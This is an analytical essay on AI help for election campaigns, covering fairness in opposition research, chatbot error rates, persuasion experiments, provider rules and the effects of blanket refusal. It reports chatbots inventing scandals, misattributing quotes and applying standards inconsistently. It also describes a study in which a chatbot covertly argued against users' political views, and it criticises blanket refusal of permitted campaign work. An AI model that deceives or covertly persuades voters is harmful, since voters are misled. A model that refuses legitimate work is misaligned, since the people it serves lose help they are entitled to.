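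Equal effort means searching the same kinds of sources equally thoroughly and applying the same standard of proof. If Hall complains that her file is four times as long as Reyes's, the model can fairly reply that it looked just as hard for material on Reyes, provided it lists what it searched in both cases. But it shouldn't present the number of controversies as showing who has the worse record. Hall's twelve controversies average 0.6 for each year in office and Reyes's three average 1.5, and one case of bribery matters more than several late expense forms.

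A blanket refusal applies the same rule to both campaigns but favours Hall, because Reyes's campaign loses help in finding twelve controversies about Hall, while Hall's loses help in finding three about Reyes.

Equal effort is the best of these approaches, but it is hard to carry out. A national newspaper covers a minister every week and a councillor almost never, so searching its archive for both isn't equal effort. The model should also look in council minutes and the local press. The articles a model finds may lean to one side, too. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), an audit of AI agents, started from articles that chatbots had cited in answers about the 2026 US midterms. For three of its five questions, there were too few right-leaning articles to make a balanced set.

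A model can also apply its standard of proof inconsistently. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, a start-up's account of its test of four chatbots, reports that when asked about political corruption, ChatGPT said it wouldn't call anyone legally corrupt without a conviction, then offered a shortlist that named Donald Trump as "the clearest top case". A campaign researcher needs the model to keep to a standard, such as a court ruling, an official record or reports from two independent outlets. The file should also label allegations as allegations.

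An auditor can check for equal effort with a name-swap test on invented records, such as a packet of votes, news reports and court documents containing twelve controversies. The model should find the same twelve whichever politician's name and party are on the packet. Invented records are more useful here than in a test of leaflets because two politicians' real records never match this closely. Such a test is worth running because the models of 2024 were more willing to criticise Donald Trump's policies than Joe Biden's.

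### How often the findings are wrong

In Forum AI's test of chatbots, nearly 36% of answers about elections contained at least one factual error, Bloomberg reported in *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Forum AI gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok 3,136 prompts about politics, the economy, health and other news, and collected 12,542 responses. Forum AI's own account gives figures for broader groups of questions, with errors in about 30% of all responses and about a third of responses on topics relevant to voters, including Iran and the economy.

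Across all topics, 9% of ChatGPT's responses contained an error, compared with 25% of Gemini's, 41% of Claude's and 43% of Grok's. On elections, Grok's error rate was nearly 52%, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), a fuller copy of the Bloomberg story. Two campaigns could therefore get files of very different quality just because they subscribe to different products.

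These figures are rough. Forum AI graded the responses with its own AI judges, which agreed with a panel of experts 86% of the time, so a fair number of individual verdicts may be wrong. Anthropic said it would welcome reviewing the underlying data. The questions were also about news in general, and a model working from documents the campaign supplies may do better.

For opposition research, the error rate per claim matters more than the rate per answer. If a typical election answer makes ten factual claims, each equally likely to be wrong and independent of the others, a 36% chance of at least one error implies that about 4.4% of claims are wrong (1 − 0.64^(1/10)). A file on Hall with fifty claims would then contain about two errors on average, with an 89% chance of at least one (1 − 0.64^5). Ten claims per answer is only a guess, but with any similar number a campaign would be reckless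 to print a long file without checking it.

Checking is harder because the errors don't stand out. Forum AI found that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were also the most likely to contain buried mistakes. Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics* reports that the chatbots made errors in 44% of Forum AI's breaking-news answers and 26% of those on lasting topics. The higher error rate on breaking news matters because campaigns want research most urgently when a story about a rival has just broken.

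Asking the model to check its own findings only partly solves the problem. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) tested models on claims drawn from 24,611 rated by the American fact-checking site PolitiFact. The models were unreliable even with web search and extra reasoning, but did well when given a curated database of fact-checks. Newer models may need less help. For now, a party will get better results by supplying the official voting record than by telling the model to search the web.

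The wording of a request can also introduce errors. If a staff member asks why Reyes voted to close a clinic, the question assumes that she did. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) tested three models with loaded questions like this about parties' positions and found that they didn't consistently reject the false assumption, even when they had learned the facts. Asking how Reyes voted on the clinic is safer. Campaign staff are especially likely to ask loaded questions because they already believe the worst of their rival.

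### Who bears the errors

A party can spot mistakes about its own pledges, but it knows much less about its rival's. Earlier evaluations cited by Peters and colleagues found that models' accounts of party positions deviated from the official ones by 25–54%. The target of an attack leaflet is best placed to notice a mistake in it, but probably won't see the leaflet until it has been delivered to voters.

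Models have made such mistakes about real politicians. In Forum AI's test, Claude attributed two quotes about campaign strategy to Representative Raúl Grijalva, who had died months earlier. NPR had attributed them to his daughter, Adelita Grijalva. One of the articles that *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* collected for a question about Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed misattributed views about the September 11 attacks to him. An agent that doesn't check its search results could repeat that claim and cite the article.

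The British think tank Demos found that chatbots can invent political scandals. On 27 March 2026, before the Scottish election, it asked each of five services 75 questions about three real constituencies (Robinson, *The New Election Threat*). About 34% of the responses contained factual errors. Replika, a companion chatbot, invented a nepotism accusation against a candidate and, on another occasion, an expenses scandal (Lepper, 2026). Gemini misstated a candidate's position on assisted dying. The Gemini error is more relevant because few campaigns would do research with Replika. The test also lasted only one day.

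Little-known candidates probably suffer most from these errors, although no published test seems to compare error rates for little-known and well-known candidates. A model has fewer documents about them to draw on and is more likely to confuse them with someone of the same name. Fact-checkers are also less likely to have examined claims about a councillor than about a minister.

Even equal numbers of errors would affect the two candidates differently. If the model adds one false controversy to each file, it is then one of 13 items in Hall's file (8%) and one of four in Reyes's (25%). Voters already know Hall, but the false item might be the only thing they ever hear about Reyes. Hall also has a press office to correct false claims.

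Equal effort therefore requires the model to say when it has found little. If it finds only three controversies, it should report that number and list the sources it searched, rather than keep looking until the file seems long enough. Each item should include a link and the exact supporting passage, so a staff member can check all three in a few minutes.

### Praise without attacks

A provider could avoid many of these problems by letting its model praise candidates but not attack them. The target of an attack never agreed to the conversation and can't correct the model before the attack does harm. A false boast is easier for the candidate to catch, and if she misses it or lets it stand, her rivals have reason to point it out. The provider would also face fewer defamation claims, and nobody would have to decide which parts of a politician's private life are acceptable to attack.

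OpenAI's campaign restrictions treat praise and attacks alike. However, rules against defamation and insults apply mainly to attacks, so a model that applies them too cautiously would come close to allowing only praise.

The strongest objection to a praise-only rule is that it protects incumbents. Hall has a twenty-year record, and the case for replacing her depends on what is wrong with it. The model would write about the homes she built but wouldn't help Reyes point out that half of them are still empty. Reyes has little record to praise, so the rule would help Hall more. Some models' refusals to criticise rulers who already punish criticism protect those rulers in a similar way.

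Defenders can answer that newcomers are the easiest people to smear, because voters know too little about them to recognise a false claim. This is a good argument for strict rules on evidence, but it doesn't justify refusing to help Reyes accurately criticise how Hall ran her department. A model could write attacks based on public conduct, with a source for every claim, and refuse those that rely on rumour or on private matters unrelated to the job. Hall would still face more criticism than Reyes, but it would be about things she did in office.

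## How far do AI-written campaign messages move voters?

In experiments, AI models persuade people most in conversation and somewhat less with a single written message, and tailoring the argument to the person adds very little. Effects in real campaigns are likely to be smaller, because voters, unlike study participants, aren't paid to listen. The more adverts move voters, the more it matters if one campaign gets a better attack advert than its rival. The dispute between providers also depends partly on this. OpenAI's ban on scaled messaging protects voters mainly if such messages would change their minds, and Anthropic's decision to allow targeting is less risky if tailoring adds little.

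### Conversations about candidates

In December 2025, *Nature* published a test of AI persuasion around three national elections. The researchers randomly assigned people to chat with an AI model that argued for one of two leading candidates. The model was instructed to be respectful and factual, and participants knew it would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

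In the American test, 2,306 people rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump on a 100-point scale before and after the chat. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, roughly four times the effect of traditional adverts tested in 2016 and 2020. Waldron says the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points, but a co-author quoted in Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads* puts the figure at 2.3. These are points on the preference scale, so a shift of 3.9 doesn't mean that 3.9% of voters switched sides.

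The effects were much larger in the other two countries. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the models moved opposing voters by about 10 points. Americans may have had firmer opinions about Trump and Harris. A test on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs also produced double-digit shifts, which fits this explanation. If the explanation is right, a new party that few voters know has more to gain from a persuasive chatbot than an established party does.

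Canada and Poland have more than two parties, but the models argued only for the Liberal and Conservative leaders in Canada and for two presidential candidates in Poland. The study therefore can't show what happens when eight parties compete. If a chatbot for the farmers' party talks a voter out of supporting the Greens, she may switch to the Social Democrats rather than the farmers' party.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

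*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a larger study published in *Science* the same month, looked at policy issues instead of candidates. In the study, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 issues for an average of nine minutes. They rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

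Models were most persuasive when they supplied a lot of information. A model moved people 10.6 points when the researchers told it to concentrate on facts and evidence, compared with 8.3 points when they told it only to be as persuasive as it could. Appeals to moral values and personal storytelling, which political persuasion theory recommends, were less persuasive than facts.

Extra training also made the messages more persuasive. The researchers built a second model to predict which of several draft replies would be most persuasive, and sent that one. This raised the effect of a small open-weight Llama model from about 6 points to 9, about the same as a version of GPT-4o. A party could run a model of that size on a laptop, where no provider could monitor its use.

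A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI models with skilled people. Its 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI models still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers and 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public.

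The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. This narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The gap closed when the researchers restricted the AI to messages of about 50 words, sent after a delay of about 90 seconds. The AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. Without those limits, it wrote nearly 300 words almost instantly and made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation, compared with about 12 when restricted.

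### A single written message

Most campaign material is one-way. In the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues also gave some participants a 200-word AI-written message, about the length of a fundraising email. Reading it moved them 6.1 points when GPT-4o wrote it and 6.9 when GPT-4.5 did. Conversations with the same models moved participants 2.9 and 3.6 points more, so the written message had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation.

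That figure measures a message's effect on someone who reads it, not what a campaign gains by having AI write it. Measuring that gain requires a comparison with messages written by people, and here the evidence is less striking. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) reviews early experiments in which messages written by GPT-3 raised support for policies such as a smoking ban by 2–4%. Comparisons with human writers gave mixed results.

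AI may help weaker writers most. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had people in Britain write a paragraph on a political proposal, then edit an AI version until it reflected their opinion. Readers who didn't know which was which found the AI versions clearer and much more informative, and thought the writers more confident. The difference was greatest for people whose own writing seemed unsure. A volunteer at the farmers' party would therefore gain more from AI than a professional speechwriter at the Social Democrats.

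The AI versions also made writers seem more politically extreme, which most of them said they didn't want. Still, the writers edited the AI's text only 23% of the time. In a follow-up with 8,798 new readers, the more the AI text changed the impression of the writer, the more persuasive it was.

A campaign can also compare a chatbot with the adverts it already runs. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, showed some Americans a 30–60 second video arguing that illegal immigrants should qualify for cheaper in-state college tuition. Others discussed the policy with one of four AI models. The video raised support by 13.5 percentage points and the chatbots by 20.3 on average. An earlier experiment in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) found no difference between a campaign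 video and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so newer models seem to have become more persuasive. But the chatbots used about 600 words, while the video lasted a minute or less, and the researchers measured opinions immediately afterwards.

### Fifty versions of the same email

In experiments, tailoring messages to individuals has helped less than its reputation suggests. In the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues tested three ways of personalising the conversation, including giving the model the participant's initial opinion and reasons for it, and training the model using details such as age, gender and party. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of about 8.5, and no method added more than one point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic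 one.

Other evidence suggests that personalization makes AI more persuasive. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponent. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, participants rated AI messages that matched their ideology as more persuasive and were willing to give the politician who sent them about $2 more out of $100. But people can find a message persuasive without changing their minds, and the largest study measured changes of opinion directly.

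If knowing a person's own reasons for an opinion adds less than half a point, tailoring the farmers' party's fifty emails by age group probably adds even less. The party would do better to write one good email.

These experiments tested different wording for different people. Targeting also includes choosing whom to contact, which they didn't test. A party that uses data to find undecided voters may gain a lot from sending them all the same message. The experiments also don't address the objection that targeting hides messages from other voters, which would be a reason to restrict targeting even if it won no votes.

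### Donations and signatures

Campaigns also want people to act, and persuading someone to act seems to work differently from changing their opinion. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and democratic reform. To sign, they had to enter a name and email address on a separate website. A conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

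The approaches that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Focusing on facts about the issue worked well for changing opinions but was the least effective of eight approaches for signing, at 16.2 points. A mixture of techniques was the most effective for signing, at 23.7 points. The effect on opinions was greatest among people who had not supported the cause, while the effect on signing was greatest among people who already did. Choosing the audience could help here, since a party would want to send its appeal for money to its supporters and its arguments to everyone else.

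In the last part of the debater study, AI also raised more money than professional fundraisers. Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and had some of them talk about Save the Children with either Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional fundraiser. Compared with a chat about something else, the fundraisers increased donations by 6.6p per person and Claude by 21.3p. The sums were small and a charity is easier to like than a party, but the result suggests that campaigns have reason to use AI for fundraising.

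### When nobody has to listen

In most of these experiments, the researchers paid people to read or talk. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) instead studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. The researchers built a chatbot with features like ChatGPT's and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

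A single open conversation changed support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 21 percentage points, while eight weeks of covert argument changed it by about 1 point, too little to distinguish from zero.

One reason is that the subject seldom came up. After five weeks the chatbot had mentioned basic income to only a third of the group. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the home page, but 40% of the group still never saw the argument. On a more sensitive scale, the covert chatbot had an average effect of 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). Being in the covert group raised the chance of seeing the argument by 51 percentage points, so the effect on those it reached was about 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or 0.07. The open conversation had an effect of 0.36. People who saw the covert argument therefore moved only about a fifth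 as far, probably because a passing remark is much less persuasive than a full discussion.

A party's chatbot wouldn't need to hide its purpose, so the 21-point figure is closer to the effect it could have on a voter who agreed to talk. But getting voters to agree would be difficult. Velez and colleagues estimate that only about 0.7% of conversations on their platform concerned the midterms, although the election was weeks away. They add that people who do bring up politics tend to be the most engaged, and therefore the hardest to persuade.

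Participants in the experiments heard only one side, but voters in a real campaign also hear from rival parties. In an eight-party election, a voter who has just talked to the farmers' party's chatbot may see a Green leaflet the next morning. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, make this point about both December studies and note that real political advertising probably shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point. If every party has an equally good chatbot, much of the effect may cancel out, but the effect matters more if a provider's model argues well for seven parties and badly for the eighth.

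The effects also fade. About a third of the American effect in the *Nature* study remained after a month, as did 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect in the *Science* study. In the debater study, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. A conversation in the last week of a campaign therefore does far more to win votes than one in the spring. Fading matters less for donations, since the party keeps the money even if the donor loses enthusiasm.

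The experiments could also understate the effect. People might trust a familiar assistant more than a stranger, and repeated conversations might add up. Velez and colleagues found little sign that repetition mattered, since people who were likely to hear the argument more often didn't shift their views further. But the covert remarks in their study were brief, and nobody seems to have tested eight weeks of open campaigning by chatbot. Even if the effect is small, it could decide a close election.

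### Persuasive and wrong

The most persuasive models in the *Science* study tended to be the least accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to focus on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a model with every persuasive advantage would move people 15.9 points, but that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

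The false claims don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told a Llama model to make facts up, it made more false claims but wasn't more persuasive. More likely, a model that makes many claims runs out of true ones. If so, a provider could insist on accuracy without making a party's chatbot much less effective, as long as the model has enough true material.

Voters can't be relied on to catch false claims. In the debater study, participants who heard more false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up. This supports a rule like Anthropic's against false and misleading political content.

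Such a rule might not affect all parties equally. In all three countries in the *Nature* study, models arguing for the right-leaning candidate made more inaccurate claims than models arguing for the other side. The researchers suggest that the models reproduce a human pattern, since other studies have found that right-wing users share more inaccurate information online. A conservative party would therefore get a chatbot that makes more mistakes, and a strict accuracy filter would block more of the chatbot's text. Correcting the inaccurate claims would serve that party better than removing facts altogether, because doing so cut the model's effect by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland.

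### Which rules address the largest effects

The providers' rules match this evidence unevenly.

| Use of AI | Effect in paid experiments | OpenAI's rule | Anthropic's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that argues with voters | Roughly 2–13 points on a 100-point scale | Forbidden | Allowed if it says it is an AI |
| Written message sent in bulk | 6–7 points for those who read it | Forbidden | Allowed if not deceptive |
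| Tailoring the argument | Adds about 0.4 points | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Script for a human canvasser | Not tested | Allowed | Allowed |

OpenAI's ban on campaign chatbots has the best support, because conversation has the largest effect on each person and campaigns can't offer it on a large scale without AI. The case for the ban is weaker if few voters want to talk to a chatbot, because the average effect on the electorate is the share of voters reached multiplied by the effect on each. If 1% of voters talk to the chatbot and move 10 points, the average shift is 0.1 points. An email that 20% of voters read would produce a larger average shift, 0.2 points, even if it moved each reader by 1 point.

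A party that can't use AI will still send an email, so the ban on bulk email removes only the difference between the AI's text and what a staff member would have written. The evidence suggests this difference is often small. The ban on tailored wording does even less to limit persuasion. Both rules prevent few voters from changing their minds, though they may still be worthwhile for other reasons, such as keeping campaign promises visible to everyone.

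Requiring chatbots to identify themselves, as Anthropic does, probably won't make them much less persuasive, since participants in the *Nature* study knew they were talking to an AI and changed their minds anyway. A provider that wanted to allow campaign chatbots but limit their advantage could cap the length and speed of their replies, the only change that made the AI no more persuasive than the debaters.

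## Who gains when every campaign is refused?

A model can save a campaign a lot of work even if it never changes a voter's mind. It can summarise a 90-page housing report and draft a press release, which frees a staff member to knock on doors. If every provider refused every party, they would all lose this help. A party with forty paid writers would hardly notice, but a party whose treasurer writes its leaflets might have to produce fewer of them.

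Critics of blanket refusal argue that it can leave some parties worse off than others even though it applies to all of them. This is awkward for its defenders, who value it mainly because it treats parties the same. Which parties lose most depends on how much each campaign would gain from AI and how easily it could find a substitute.

### Thirty-two hours a week

Refusing every campaign could set small ones back more than large ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model would save each campaign 32 hours of work a week, whatever its size, because each has one manifesto to summarise and one website to update. If everyone works 40 hours a week and the model refuses to help, a team of four loses 20% of its 160 hours, while a team of a hundred loses 0.8% of its 4,000.

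Refusing every campaign affects small and large teams equally if the model would save each person the same amount of time. If it would save eight hours of a 40-hour week, refusal costs a team of four 32 hours and a team of 100 people 800 hours, which is 20% of working time for both. If the large team also has better tools and would save 12 hours a person, it loses 30%, and refusal hurts it more than the small team.

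| Time the model saves | Small team's loss | Large team's loss | Large team's output relative to small team's, with AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 hours per campaign | 20% | 0.8% | 21 times | 25 times |
| 8 hours per person | 20% | 20% | 25 times | 25 times |
| 8 hours per person in the small team, 12 in the large | 20% | 30% | 27 times | 25 times |

In the last two columns, each hour saved counts as an hour of extra work. On that assumption, refusal widens the gap between the teams only if the small team was saving a larger share of its time than the other team.

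Real campaigns probably fall somewhere between these cases. A party needs one manifesto however many people it employs, but a large party also has more candidates to brief and more letters to answer. Even equal percentage losses could hurt the small team more, because its 32 hours may produce its only leaflet, while the large team's 800 may go on a tenth round of edits.

The best available evidence on how AI use varies with firm size comes from the AAPC survey of American political consultants. Of those at firms with more than 25 staff, 61% said their firm paid for enterprise or custom AI tools, compared with 14% at firms with five or fewer. Staff at the larger firms were also more likely to have used AI agents, which carry out several steps of a task on their own (49% against 33%). They were also more likely to expect to use AI significantly more in the midterms than in 2024 (72%, compared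 with 44% at the smallest firms).

These figures suggest that savings grow with staff, perhaps faster than staff numbers. But they measure what firms buy and try, not how many hours they save, and they come from consultancies rather than parties. One cheap subscription might help a two-person firm more than an enterprise contract helps a firm of fifty. The claim that refusal hurts small campaigns most is therefore plausible, but nobody seems to have measured the effect.

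### Republicans, Democrats and their tools

Campaigns that use AI more would lose more if every provider refused them. AAPC found that 64% of Republican consultants used AI daily in March 2026, compared with 49% of Democrats. A gap of that size between two groups of about 96 people could just about be chance, but the previous year's survey found a similar gap, 44% against 28%. If every provider had refused campaign work in 2026, Republicans would probably have had to change their habits more than Democrats.

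Some Democrats have already chosen to do without certain AI models. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* reports that the Democratic National Committee bars its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude but allows Gemini, which an official said works well with the committee's existing tools. If OpenAI and Anthropic refused all campaign work, the committee's staff would lose nothing, but if Google did, they would lose their main model.

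In practice, companies set their rules separately, so one may well refuse campaign requests while the others help. The effect on each party then depends on which products its staff use. In Anchor Change's survey of campaign professionals, 82% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans used Claude, while 43% of Democrats and 74% of Republicans used ChatGPT. Those percentages imply that only about 28 Democrats and 31 Republicans responded.

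Campaigns & Elections' *A New Survey Reveals How Campaign Pros Are Actually Using AI* quotes Katie Harbath, one of the survey's organisers, on possible reasons for the split. One is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over the use of AI in classified systems. Another possible reason is that Anthropic presents itself as an advocate of AI safety, which may suit the many Democrats who are cautious about AI.

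The larger AAPC survey also found that Claude was more popular with Democrats, by 45% to 34%. But unlike the smaller survey, it found that ChatGPT was more popular with Democrats too, by 77% to 67%. That ten-point difference could be chance, and the smaller survey relied on volunteers, so it isn't clear which party depends more on ChatGPT.

In both surveys, far fewer Democrats than Republicans used Grok. The figures were 5% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans in the AAPC survey, and about 4% and 45% in the smaller one. Grok's maker doesn't forbid campaigning, so if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all refused campaign work, many Republicans could keep using a tool they already know, while most Democrats would have to learn a new one or do without.

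Who gains also depends on the kind of work a provider refuses. According to Anchor Change, 61% of Republican professionals use AI to make content such as images and video, about double the Democratic rate. A rule against messaging at scale that covers images and video, as OpenAI's does, would therefore probably affect Republicans more than a rule against help with research would.

### Newcomers and cheap tools

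An incumbent starts a campaign with a familiar name, press contacts and a list of past donors. A challenger has to build these quickly, usually with less money, so a cheap AI assistant should help her more. Schneier on Security makes this argument about American elections. It predicts that AI will matter most for challengers in safe seats, who can also use it to attract attention. Jason Palmer, a little-known Democrat, campaigned cheaply by relying heavily on AI avatars and beat Joe Biden in American Samoa's 2024 primary. Fewer than a hundred people voted there, so his win is little evidence that the approach works.

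Online adverts, an earlier cheap tool, provide better evidence. *Political Advertising Online and Offline* (Fowler, Franz and colleagues, 2020) compared Facebook and television advertising by all candidates for federal, statewide and state legislative office in 2018. A much broader range of candidates advertised on Facebook than on television, especially in down-ballot races. Travis Ridout, one of the researchers, said in Washington State University's *Facebook political ads more partisan, less negative than TV* that social media can help challengers and candidates who are not well known or lack resources.

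The study shows that when a tool is cheap, more candidates use it. It doesn't show that the adverts won those candidates votes. An AI subscription is at least as easy to buy as a Facebook advert, so it may also be used by a wider range of candidates. A state legislature candidate with no press officer could get a competent press release, like those her opponent already had.

Refusing both candidates would then restore part of the incumbent's lead. How much is unknown, but it would be less if incumbents used AI better than challengers did.

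### After the political adverts stopped

The nearest real case of a company refusing every campaign comes from advertising. In October 2025, parties across the EU lost two of their main ways to advertise online when Meta and Google stopped carrying political adverts there. Meta had announced its decision in *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025) and stopped on 6 October. Both companies were reacting to an EU regulation that requires advertisers and platforms to label political adverts and limits the use of personal data to target them.

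The companies have argued that small campaigns need such adverts. Meta called them a cost-effective way for candidates to reach people, and PPC Land quotes Google as saying that affordable digital adverts are "particularly valuable to smaller campaigns". Both companies had a reason to stress this, since they were blaming the regulation for their withdrawal.

Before the ban, large parties bought most of the adverts. AlgoSoc's *What data reveals about Meta and Google’s political ad ban* (2025) examined spending on Meta in ten EU countries since 2022 and found that centre-left and centre-right parties together accounted for at least half of it in eight of them. This supports the hope that a ban makes competition fairer by taking an advantage away from rich parties.

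But a party can spend little on adverts and still depend on them. The same analysis found that small parties for pensioners, animal rights or particular regions used targeting to find their supporters. A mayoral candidate could pay to reach one town, which she can't do with an ordinary post. *How (and why) to fix political ads in the EU*, by Who Targets Me, a group that tracks online political advertising, estimates that a local candidate needs to spend only a few hundred euros on adverts. Making videos that spread without payment takes time, skill and some charisma.

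The same group later argued that the ban had helped a party that was already large. Who Targets Me's *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU’s political ad regulation* (2026) calculated that German parties and other political groups spent about €14 million on online adverts in the three months before the 2025 federal election. The AfD accounted for 2.75% of that, or roughly €400,000. The Greens spent about ten times as much, and the Christian Democrats and Social Democrats each spent about five times as much. When the adverts stopped, the AfD therefore lost less than its rivals, and it kept the large social media audience it reached without paying.

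The spending figures are useful, but they can't show that the ban won the AfD any votes. The party came second in 2025 while its rivals were still advertising, so it had other sources of support. The group also campaigns for a transparent market in political adverts, which gives it a reason to emphasise the ban's harms.

German campaigners described a milder effect. For *Wie Google und Meta die aktuellen Wahlkämpfe verändern*, Dachwitz (2026) asked parties how they were coping before three state elections in September 2026. Staff from the Christian Democrats, Social Democrats, Greens, Die Linke and BSW said they had moved money into events, posters, regional newspapers and better content. BSW also printed business cards with codes linking to its online profiles. The analyst Martin Fuchs counted 40,000 more posters in Saxony-Anhalt than at the previous election. One Green campaigner did not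 miss the adverts or the caution that came with them, but others regretted that constituency candidates could no longer pay to reach their own area.

Dachwitz didn't contact the AfD, and campaign staff have reasons to sound confident during a campaign. Still, their answers suggest that even a small party can adapt when it has something else to spend its money on. German rules on posters help because getting a good site doesn't depend on how much a party can pay.

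Daily Baltic's *Parties turn to organic posts under social media ad ban* (2026) reports that Estonia's Isamaa party now relies on politicians who draw their own viewers, including one who posts gardening and cooking videos. In the last month before the 2023 election, the party and its candidates spent €35,000 on Meta adverts, €40,000 less than the Conservative People's Party, so Isamaa had less paid reach to lose. Its secretary-general argues that unpaid posts can work better than adverts.

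None of this evidence compares votes with and without the ban, and small parties seem to have fared differently. The parties that coped best had a good substitute, such as popular politicians, an online following or local volunteers. The same is probably true of parties that lose access to AI, but their substitute would be people who can write, whom they would have to pay or persuade to volunteer.

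Advertising is also priced differently from AI. An advert that reaches twice as many people costs roughly twice as much, so a ban on adverts takes most from whoever was spending most. But rich and poor parties can buy the same AI subscription for the same monthly fee. A ban on AI help therefore removes something that poor parties could afford, so it is less likely than a ban on adverts to make the contest more equal.

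### Governments don't call it campaigning

In Hungary, the government and its allies lost the most advertising under the ban on political adverts. EDMO, a European network of fact-checkers and researchers, reports that government-affiliated actors paid for 87% of political adverts on Google and Meta in the first nine months of 2025. These actors included politicians from the governing party, Fidesz, as well as government agencies and pro-government media. The total was 4.1 billion forints, or about €10.6 million.

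Who Targets Me had warned that the opposition would find it harder to answer Fidesz without paid adverts. Fidesz lost the April 2026 election after 16 years in power, so the ban evidently didn't stop the opposition from winning. Michael Davis, writing for the University of Technology Sydney (2026), cites journalists at the Hungarian fact-checking site Lakmusz who think the ban did more good than harm because it disrupted Fidesz's propaganda. The election result doesn't prove them right, since governments lose elections for many reasons.

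Meta's ban covers adverts from government agencies as well as parties. A ban on AI help with campaigns usually wouldn't cover government work, so a housing minister could still get help with her official speeches.

Officeholders already use AI for this kind of work. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reports that, in a survey of 2,060 American federal policymakers and senior staff, six in ten used AI at least once a day. Forty per cent were likely to use it to write and edit statements, memos and reports. The respondents came from both Congress and the administration, so both parties have official staff who can use AI for this. A narrow ban would mainly hurt candidates who hold no office.

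A government can also use its official channels for plainly partisan messages. According to Axios, the White House's digital team publishes AI-generated posts that praise President Trump and attack his critics. A provider that judged requests by their sender might treat such a post as public information. It would do better to judge the requested text, and to refuse to write an official post attacking an opponent whenever it would refuse to write the opponent's reply.

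Even that has limits, because a government may not need the provider. Schneier on Security mentions public bodies in Singapore, Sweden and Switzerland that are building their own models for administration. An opposition party can't normally use the civil service's model to write its reply. In some countries it would be at a further disadvantage because the models tend not to criticise rulers.

### Parties that obey the rules

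A ban does the most harm to those who obey it. Political adverts kept appearing after Meta and Google banned them. The Irish Times' *Politician advertisements continue on Meta despite ban introduced last year* (2026) found that adverts by Irish politicians were still running in September 2026, and that Meta rejects them once someone points them out. In SEE Check's *The Consequences of Meta's Political Ad Ban*, a Lakmusz journalist describes many breaches by political actors in Hungary. Researchers in Cyprus found election adverts on sale there, and told Tech Policy Press that the platforms' detection systems were "not there yet".

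Arning concludes in *To Ban or not to Ban?*, from monitoring the Hungarian election, that the ban on political adverts made them harder to find but did not end them. A party that obeyed the ban had to compete with parties that kept advertising.

The advantage from cheating may be small, though. In Saxony-Anhalt, Who Targets Me found that only a few hundred adverts mentioning the AfD, the Christian Democrats or the Social Democrats had slipped through. They reached few people, and very few came from official campaigns. If the company removes most of the adverts, cheating can't replace a proper advertising campaign.

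A ban on AI help is harder to enforce than a ban on adverts. Everyone can see an advert, and a rival can report it, but only the provider can see a party's conversations with a model. A leaflet also looks much the same whether a person or a model wrote it. Among campaign professionals who use AI for material that voters see, only 12% told Anchor Change that they always disclose it. Candidates' declared payments to OpenAI seldom show how they used its products.

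When a model refuses every campaign request, a dishonest party risks little by asking for a leaflet and calling it a school assignment. If the model believes the lie, the party gets its leaflet while an honest rival is refused. The model can catch some of these lies, but a staff member who describes her work truthfully will always be easier to refuse.

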